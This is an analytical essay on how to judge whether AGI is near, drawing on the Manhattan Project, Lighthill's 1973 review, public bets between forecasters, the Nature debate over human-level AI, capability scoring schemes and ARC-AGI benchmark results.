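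The Frisch–Peierls memorandum estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. The correct figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, because the true radius is about four times the memorandum's estimate and mass grows with the cube of the radius. An aircraft can carry either mass, so the memorandum was still right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. The calculation was good evidence because it could have ruled the project out. If the correct answer had been 40 tonnes, nobody could have dropped the bomb from an aircraft.

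A British committee code-named MAUD spent more than a year checking whether an atomic bomb was feasible. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb was practicable and would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235. It expected a plant making enough for three bombs a month to cost £5 million, and the material for the first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943. American spending began with a $6,000 grant in February 1940 and grew quickly during 1942. On 2 December of that year Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and later that month President Roosevelt approved a plan that itemised about $500 million. The Chicago experiment was an interim test that the project could have failed, but it tested only the kind of reactor that would make plutonium, and the case for a uranium bomb still rested on theory.

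MAUD's budget and date were also wrong. One enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost about $500 million, about 25 times the committee's figure, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. No one knew the best way to separate uranium-235, so the Americans built several kinds of plant at once. A funder who had insisted on a reliable budget or a proven separation method would have refused. But the backers did know that a bomb small enough to carry was physically possible, what material it would need, and roughly how much.

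Nobody has a number for AGI comparable to critical mass. Developers can use scaling laws to predict fairly well how much better a model will get at guessing the next fragment of text if they train it with more computation. They don't know how good at this a model would have to be to have general intelligence, or whether any level would be enough. But it would be too strict to demand such a number from every technology. Nobody could calculate in advance whether a vaccine would prevent polio, so researchers ran trials. The lack of such a number for AGI is a reason to rely on well-designed trials, and to release large sums only as a project passes them.

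### The request for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of other customers' orders. All 12 commissioners approved the report after hearing 59 expert witnesses on a range of issues concerning China.

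The recommendation contained no budget, timetable or interim test. Its definition of AGI also set two targets, requiring a system to be "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could reach the first and fall far short of the second, so a contractor would not know when the job was done.

Most of the report's evidence on AI concerned China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission counted 575,258 Chinese research articles against 359,415 American ones, and found that China had set up more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018. The Commission also described Chinese efforts to collect data and to use AI in weapons. This is evidence of rivalry, but it barely changes the odds that AGI is near, because China would train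 AI students and publish papers either way.

Critics who read the Commission's report of nearly 800 pages found AGI mentioned only in the recommendations. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but they found nothing in the report to support this. They pointed out that China's 2017 AI plan set targets for the size of an industry, a much more ordinary ambition. They also found elementary mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". These mistakes suggest that no specialist had checked the text, though they don't show that AGI is infeasible. A more serious complaint was that the Commission did not explain who would run the project, whether rival companies would have to merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, or whether their foreign employees could take part.

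Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had advised his colleagues to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. This is the cost-asymmetry argument applied to a rival. The atomic bomb's backers reasoned the same way about Germany. They were mistaken, since the Germans had never mounted an industrial effort, but they also had independent grounds for thinking that a bomb would work. Kuiken offered only the fear of a rival. That fear is a good reason to pay for better intelligence and a contingency plan, but it does not show that a crash programme would succeed or add much to what American companies were already spending.

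No such programme seems to have followed. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project at its launch in November 2025. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed over $5 billion to 278 projects under the mission. It aims to speed up scientific research with AI, so the money does not depend on AGI arriving. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) adds that overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027.

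Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which their bill defines partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing. The bill would outlaw the kind of machine the Commission had wanted the government to acquire.

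The Commission's attention has widened. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then its vice-chair, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese outlet 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers data and the "AI tech stack", among other topics, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as its main concerns. Better data would be useful whenever AGI arrived, so it is much easier to justify than a race.

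### Lighthill's review and the cuts that followed

Britain once commissioned a feasibility review of AI and acted on it. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to write it. In the report, published in 1973, he approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and of computer models of the brain, but was scathing about attempts to join the two by building general-purpose robots. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

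His main technical argument was about combinatorial explosion. Many programs of the time planned by trying out sequences of actions. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. A program that could handle a few toy blocks on a table would therefore have too many sequences to try in an ordinary room, so its success with the blocks was poor evidence of what it could become.

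John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion and that much of their work consisted of finding ways to search less. He also argued that AI had its own subject, the methods by which anything can solve problems, and did not have to be justified by its usefulness to automation or biology. Both points were fair, but McCarthy could not point to the evidence Lighthill wanted, a program that worked on more than toy problems.

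The council reduced its support, and British AI shrank to a few universities. Lighthill had expected that over the next 25 years automation and brain modelling would each grow closer to neighbouring disciplines, and that the work linking the two would fall away. His forecast held up well for about that long, as vision, speech and robotics became separate specialities and general-purpose robots did not appear. He was less perceptive about chess. He had described the best programs as no better than experienced amateurs, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, within his 25 years. Deep Blue won largely by searching fast, with chess knowledge that people had built into it, so he had a point in doubting that chess programs showed general intelligence.

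Researchers eventually got round Lighthill's objection in a way he had barely considered, by training neural networks on huge amounts of data to learn which possibilities were worth pursuing. Lighthill was right that the known methods would not suffice, and anyone who concluded that AGI was unlikely within ten years was right too. But his argument could not show what new methods might do after that. The cuts also made it hard for Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student in Edinburgh, to get funding in Britain. He moved to the United States and later did much to develop neural networks. By 1983 the British government was paying to rebuild the field through its Alvey programme.

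### What skeptics say would change their minds

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus reproduces a list of unsolved problems that he drafted in the summer of 2025. Language models invent facts, reason and plan poorly, and fail in unfamiliar circumstances. They lack a stable model of the world, so they make illegal moves in chess. They cannot estimate how reliable their answers are, and they seldom work without human help. He adds that the "last mile" is always hard, giving the example of Waymo's cars, which could drive around Menlo Park a decade ago but had not yet driven through a winter in Buffalo.

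Marcus drew up the list to attack forecasts of AGI within two or three years, and he found it laughable that anyone expected all these problems to be solved, in production, in that time. His objection is compatible with a substantial chance of AGI within ten years. He also thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and writes that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

In late 2025, one skeptic on an internet forum listed six kinds of evidence that would do much to change his mind and weighted each out of five. He gave a five to progress on basic research problems, including generalisation, data efficiency, continual learning and reliability. He also gave a five to new and correct ideas that a model had produced by itself, in science or another discipline. Driverless cars with no human backup and profitable new uses of humanoid robots each got a four. Profits for businesses that use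 AI got a three, as did a program that learned the video game StarCraft II without first copying human players.

Another participant replied that the field had already achieved five of the six "to substantial degrees". The skeptic found this phrase too subjective and objected that Waymo still kept people in the loop. Both had a point, because the list had weights but no pass marks, so two people could disagree about whether the same car counted.

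A request for evidence is useful only if a system could meet it before AGI exists, because a funder who waits for AGI itself will be too late to prepare for it.

| What skeptics ask for | Could a system short of AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Far fewer invented facts | Yes |
| Learning a game with as little practice as people need | Yes |
| Driverless cars with no human in reserve | Yes |
| Profits for businesses that use AI | Yes, and so can ordinary software |
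| New scientific ideas without human help | Yes, one field at a time |
| Keeping what it learns over months of work | Yes, though it would be close to the strictest definition |
| Solutions to all of Marcus's problems, in production | Probably not |
| Doing every task at least as well as people | No |

To be useful evidence, a result must be achievable early and more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. Business profits are weak evidence because good accounting software can also raise them. Learning that lasts over months would be much stronger evidence, because an AI system capable of it could improve at many jobs without its developers preparing it for each one.

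### The demand for a roadmap

Six researchers made a more sweeping objection in November 2026. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, were replying to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Hinton, which predicted that AI companies would fully automate their own research by 2028 and that superhuman AI would soon follow. Their argument runs as follows:

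1. Chan and his co-authors do not specify how automated research would lead to superhuman AI, and a bottleneck could stop it at many points, such as hardware, data or missing discoveries in cognitive science.
2. Nobody else has a precise roadmap to AGI either, because nobody knows how to achieve it. Anyone who knew "would have done so already".
3. The companies are therefore relying on AI systems to find the way by themselves, and there is no evidence that this is even remotely likely.
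4. The expectation of AGI soon is therefore baseless, and any rational estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe should be tiny.

The first step is a reasonable criticism of a confident date. The second wrongly assumes that knowing how to do something means having done it. The MAUD committee knew in 1941 how an atomic bomb could be built, four years before the first one existed. The assumption also makes the demand for a roadmap impossible to satisfy, because if anyone with a real roadmap would already have built AGI, nobody could ever present one in advance. The absence of a roadmap would then be equally certain ten years before AGI and a hundred years before it, so its likelihood ratio would be 1.

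The last step of the argument doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude from the possible bottlenecks that the claim of imminent AGI is "highly uncertain", but a few paragraphs later they call the probability of catastrophe "vanishingly slim". Great uncertainty about whether something will happen is a reason to avoid both very high and very low probabilities. To justify such a low probability, they would need evidence that at least one of the bottlenecks is real and will last.

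A weaker version of the objection is sound. Even projects with a clear plan often run late, so the lack of a roadmap should lower the probability of AGI in any particular decade. It is also a strong reason not to spend public money on one technical route, because the applicant cannot say what the money would buy at each stage. It is a much weaker reason not to prepare for AGI. Developers have repeatedly trained larger language models, tested what they could do, and found abilities that nobody had planned in detail. They might reach AGI in the same way.

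### Do skeptics move the goalposts?

Believers in near-term AGI often complain that skeptics name a task, then decide the task never mattered once a machine does it. Chess is the standard example. Skeptics reply that people can learn that a test was a bad one. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to suspect that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat a world champion, and Deep Blue's win showed that it did not.

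The same dispute came up over the weighted list. Another forum member asked the skeptic who wrote it whether a score of 40% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, would be evidence that AI might contribute to real mathematics within six or seven years. The best model at the time scored 18%, and models have since passed 40% easily. The skeptic did not accept this as evidence, arguing that grandmaster chess takes creativity in humans but not in computers, and that solving set problems might be similar. The forum member replied that one could say this about any success short of the real task, which would make it impossible to have evidence of progress before the progress was complete.

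Probability theory supports the questioner up to a point. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a skeptic puts near-term AGI at 10%, gives a model a 20% chance of passing some test, and would drop to 8% if it failed. Then the estimate after a pass, x, must satisfy

0.2x + 0.8 × 8% = 10%,

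which gives x = 18%. Nobody can consistently count failures as evidence against AGI and treat successes as irrelevant. But a skeptic who says beforehand that neither result would matter is consistent, and the author of the list was close to this position on FrontierMath.

Results from 2026 come closer to the evidence he himself had asked for. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. These look like new and correct ideas, although some mathematicians doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the papers. Another forum skeptic had written that if AGI were coming before 2030, he would expect Anthropic's Claude to be better at the video game Pokémon. In May 2026 a Claude model finished the game for the first time, and in June a newer one finished a remake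 of it in about 50 hours. If these two skeptics have not raised their estimates at all, it is fair to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

It applies to optimists as well. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of dated forecasts, grades that as mostly false. It also gives a failing grade to the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, because lines of code are not the relevant measure. The reviewer found that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated progress, but warned of a selection effect, since people who expect dramatic change are more likely to make notable predictions. An optimist who merely postpones the date after each miss shows the same inconsistency by treating failures as irrelevant.

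### A bet with terms fixed in advance

The best way to keep people from changing the test later is to write it down first. On 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

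Four of the tasks are ones we might expect ordinary adults to manage: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without invented facts, and mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two take expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

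A panel that both men accept will judge the result. It will allow roughly $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems. The two left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). We can infer almost nothing about Marcus's estimate from the odds, since on those terms he should accept even if he thinks he will probably lose.

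A system may fail only two of the ten tasks, so it must write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Most people could do none of these. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but Brundage could lose the bet even if a system outperformed people at most paid work.

For a funder, a win for Brundage would therefore be much stronger evidence than a win for Marcus. Suppose, with invented figures, that Brundage has a 25% chance of winning if AGI is coming within ten years and a 2% chance if it is not. A planner who had put the probability of AGI within ten years at 26% should raise it to about 81% if Brundage won, but lower it only to about 21% if Marcus won.

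In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges him correct, and finds that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four. The bet is still open. Some of the tasks now look more achievable, given that Anthropic reports a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and that models have become much better at unfamiliar games. But the mathematics task requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas. After mathematicians discussed that task, the two men relaxed it by limiting it to proofs that build on results already in formal libraries. This change helps Brundage, so Marcus can hardly be said to have made the task harder after the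 fact.

*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records an earlier bet, in which two people who expected slower progress offered even odds that at most one of several milestones would occur before 2026. The milestones included a score above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. By February 2025, a prediction market gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. A system short of AGI could reach most of those milestones, so losing such a bet would be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but not to conclude that it had arrived.

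*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the bet is worth making for MacAskill's side if it has at least a 20% chance of winning. MacAskill's side could lose even if AGI arrives in 2030, because companies might take longer than three years to reorganise around it.

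## Whether today's systems are early versions of general intelligence

The bet between Marcus and Brundage runs until the end of 2027. A funder who has to decide sooner can ask whether the systems already on sale are preliminary models of AGI, meaning that they already show general intelligence in a weaker form. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was a preliminary model of later aeroplanes. Its first flight covered only 120 feet in 12 seconds, but the flight was powered and controlled, and better engines and wings could extend it. A hot-air balloon of the time could travel much further, but improving it would not have produced an aeroplane.

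K, the claim that known methods suffice for AGI, is likely if language models are like the 1903 aeroplane, because developers then mostly need more of what they have. If the models are like the balloon, somebody has to invent a missing part first, and nobody can plan when that will happen.

It is hard to tell whether today's systems are early versions of general intelligence because their abilities are so uneven. A ten-year-old is plainly an early version of a generally intelligent adult because the child is weaker at nearly everything. Language models are far better than most adults at mathematics, but without notes they cannot recall what a user told them yesterday.

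### The exchange in Nature

Four academics argued in February 2026 that the question is already closed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in the journal Nature, concluded that it does. Johnson, writing for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

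1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, so it cannot require perfection, mastery of every field or superhuman ability.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. The same standard should apply to machines.
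4. Language models behave as a generally intelligent system would. In a Turing test, where judges chat by text and guess who is human, they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Models have also won olympiad gold medals and solved PhD-level problems in several fields.
5. The things models lack, such as a body, goals of their own and freedom from error, are not essential to general intelligence.
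6. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

If this is right, today's systems are well past the preliminary stage. Chen and his co-authors recognise a higher tier of evidence, revolutionary scientific discoveries, but point out that very few people would reach it either.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the definition and the premise about behaviour. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. They also think the test evidence is much weaker than it looks. A system can score well on benchmarks without being generally intelligent, especially if its developers trained it on similar questions, and chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting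 gullible judges.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors begin their case against judging intelligence by behaviour with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue that very different processes can produce the same output, and that the process matters. Chen and colleagues reject that last premise, since they regard the human brain as only one possible design for an intelligent system. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' position to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of.

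The best evidence in the reply comes from a 2025 experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty. This weakness would matter in most jobs, but a behavioural test could detect it by recording confidence as well as verdicts. The experiment therefore shows that some behavioural tests are too coarse, not that behaviour is the wrong thing to test.

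Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. This definition also leaves open how the agent achieves them, so a system could meet it by a process unlike human thought. Much of the dispute is therefore about the empirical question of how well models cope with situations unlike those they were trained and tested on.

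The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better argument for looking inside, in a comment on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin accepts that the table would be bigger than the visible universe, but he only needs it to be conceivable. He thinks we infer intelligence when it best explains behaviour, and that the best explanation depends on what else we know, including how engineers built the system. For a funder, a table that could do everyone's job would have the same consequences as a mind that could. Knowing the mechanism is still useful because it helps to predict what a system will do in untested cases; the table, for example, would fail at any conversation its makers had left out.

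Chen and colleagues start from "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then set aside as inessential several things that models do badly. Yet remembering next week what a colleague explained today is a cognitive task that nearly everyone can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they shift from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. This obscures a middle position, that language models have some general intelligence but not enough to be AGI. Holding that position requires a way to measure how much general intelligence they have and where its limits are.

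### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers such a measure. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and leaves out physical skills and economic value. Marcus is one of the paper's many authors, although it tests behaviour.

The scheme is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each 10 points, and divided each into narrower tasks adapted from tests for people. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

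| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

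GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. Extrapolating that pace to a score of 100 in early 2029 is misleading because the gains were uneven. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 did not have.

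The total can also mislead in another way. Suppose a system earns full marks in eight abilities and zero in the other two, storing and retrieving long-term memories, for an average of 80%. As a claims handler, it would know insurance law and write excellent letters, but it would forget every instruction by the next morning and could not look up what it once knew. A system that scored 80% in every ability would have the same total and might be a decent employee. Taking the lowest score instead of the average would give the first system 0%, the second 80%, and GPT-5 0%.

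Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Judging a system by its lowest score is too harsh as a general rule, though. A blind person would lose most of the points for visual processing, and nobody would doubt her general intelligence or her ability to hold a job. It matters which ability is missing and whether something else can compensate for it.

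The memory score depends partly on what the tester allows. One memory task is to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. A model fails if the conversation has ended, but passes easily if it has saved the address to a file. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that testers can choose how to treat memory and how to weight and combine the scores. The zero for memory storage therefore fairly describes the model on its own, but not a product that keeps notes.

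Newer models would presumably score higher, but the table for GPT-5 remains in use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026), for example, takes its scores from it. Updating the table would be easy, since the tasks are public and anyone can do the grading.

Tests designed for people may also be less informative about AI. A person who does well on a few reasoning puzzles will usually reason well about other things, so a short test is informative about abilities it doesn't measure. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that this often fails for AI, where skill at one task may be a poor guide to skill at a similar one. Larger models tend to be better at many things at once, which is some evidence of a common factor, but this pattern across models doesn't guarantee that a particular model that passes one test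 will pass the next.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid this difficulty by testing how well a system learns something new. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the original version in 2019. ARC Prize, which now runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

In ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules or makes a rule depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with unfamiliar games and gives the player no worked examples.

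| Benchmark | Average person | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 64% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (early version of OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 60% | about 3% (o3, 2025) | about 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | about 48% | 0.4% (GPT-5.5) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

AI took about five years to overtake the average person on ARC-AGI-1, less than a year on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3.

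OpenAI estimated the 48% from the foundation's records. That figure can be consistent with the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, because the scoring compares a player's number of actions with a human baseline. Someone who finishes a game but takes many unnecessary actions loses marks.

Good scores on the grid puzzles proved to be weak evidence of generality. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, describes networks with only 7 million parameters and no earlier training that scored competitively. Such a network cannot hold a conversation or write a program. The report also found that entrants relied heavily on refinement loops, in which software proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it against the examples and revises it. This method works well when a problem comes with examples to check against, but few problems at work do.

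ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss, because the player has to collect its own evidence. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and thought that even an AI that solved a game might need many more actions than a person. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. People who expected AGI soon would have found this result less surprising than ARC Prize did, so it should raise p somewhat.

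### Whether the harness counts

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because the two harnesses handled memory differently. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also kept the model's private reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

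The effect on Astra was even larger, and being able to remember helped it more than extra reasoning did. TNW reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

The adapter can reasonably be counted as part of the system, because AGI is a claim about what a system can do, and customers use models inside software of this kind. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The human players also kept their thoughts between moves, so testing the model with the adapter is the fairer comparison with people. The adapter would disqualify the result if programmers had put knowledge of the games into it, because they would then have solved part of the problem themselves, but it contains no such knowledge.

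ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, which can make it harder to divide credit between the model and its tools. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. Astra made these tools itself, which counts in its favour, but the human players had no computer to program. The foundation therefore treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

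ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too. That condition is artificial for a short game, but it resembles a long job, where an employee can't keep every thought from six months of work in view and has to judge what is worth writing down. Astra was visibly good at this, with compact notes in a kind of algebra of its own, yet it still scored only 62.7%. That score is probably the better guide to work that lasts months, while 99.9% is the better guide to tasks that take an afternoon.

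OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model has saturated the benchmark, citing only the 99.9% score. The same page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI.

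ARC Prize's position is the easiest to defend. A system that learns new games faster than most people has at least one central part of general intelligence, and that part is no longer especially weak. But the model keeps nothing from a game after it ends unless the software saves a record.

### Learning from few examples

Critics have long said that language models learn far too slowly. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed about 75,000 times as many. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one.

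The reply works for skills that a model already has. Once developers have paid for the training, the amount of text it took doesn't matter to people who use the model for French or tax law. The reply fails for anything that training could not cover, such as the habits of one office or a branch of science with only a few experiments. It also fails under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is based on efficient learning.

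However, the comparison with children mixes up two kinds of learning. Adjusting a model's parameters still takes enormous amounts of data, but a trained model can pick up the rules of a new situation from very little text. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the newest measurement of this second kind of learning, suggest that a trained model can now learn some things from less experience than people need. Supporters of scaling can fairly count this as evidence for their view, since the ability emerged from bigger models and more training of the familiar kinds.

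Companies may have trained their models on similar games. The scored games are only semi-private, because ARC Prize doesn't publish them but a company's servers receive them during a test. Training on games in general would be legitimate, since people also arrive with years of practice at games and puzzles, but it would make the result less informative about fields with no practice material.

### Dependable transfer to new situations

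Transfer is the ability to use what one has learned in new circumstances. Language models have some of this ability, since Astra had some success at games it had never played. Skeptics doubt that they have it reliably. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept answering correctly after testers removed information needed to work out the answers, but faltered when testers made small changes to the questions. Answering correctly without the necessary information suggests that the models were relying on other clues.

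Those studies date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But Astra's results contain a more recent sign of the same weakness. On the same games in the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little reasoning, and its score rose again at higher settings. If a small change in settings can halve a score, an employer can't assume that a good result in one set-up will carry over to another.

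The usual reply is that people are unreliable too. Chen and colleagues cite false memories and cognitive biases, and say that error does not disqualify a person from being intelligent. That is true, but a commenter on Daily Nous noted that a philosophy professor asked about an unfamiliar topic can usually say where her answer is shaky, and her mistakes tend to fall there. People can therefore divide up work by competence and check the doubtful parts. If a model's answers all sound equally confident, somebody has to check every one, which uses up much of the time the model saved. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 0 out of 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

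Tools help with this. A model can look up a reference, run its own code or submit a proof to a checker, and models have advanced most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Scale has also helped. Neither tools nor scale has yet produced dependable judgement in areas where a computer can't check answers, and some researchers, including Yann LeCun, doubt that language models can acquire it at any size. But the ARC-AGI results show that a present weakness may not be permanent. Half a year before Astra, anyone could have cited scores below 1% as proof that these systems do not adapt to anything new.

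### Continual learning

There is less evidence of progress in memory than in any other ability. The latest broad score is still from 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, but only within a single game.

Developers have two ways to make up for the gap without changing the model. They can enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, or let the model save notes and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them expensive, inefficient and inadequate for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

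If an office worker reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens, a record of that work would fill a million-token context window in about 37 working days. Six months of work would come to more than three million tokens, and the model would have to process much of that again at every step. Larger windows would postpone the problem, but the system would eventually have to select what to keep.

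Notes are cheaper and work well for facts and explicit rules, such as a client's address or the order in which a manager wants the figures. They are less obviously suited to skills that people learn through practice and can't fully put into words. For example, an experienced claims handler senses that a claim is odd before she can say why. A model might manage without that sense if it were trained on enough claims, or it might write itself better instructions each week. Nobody can say from first principles how well this would work.

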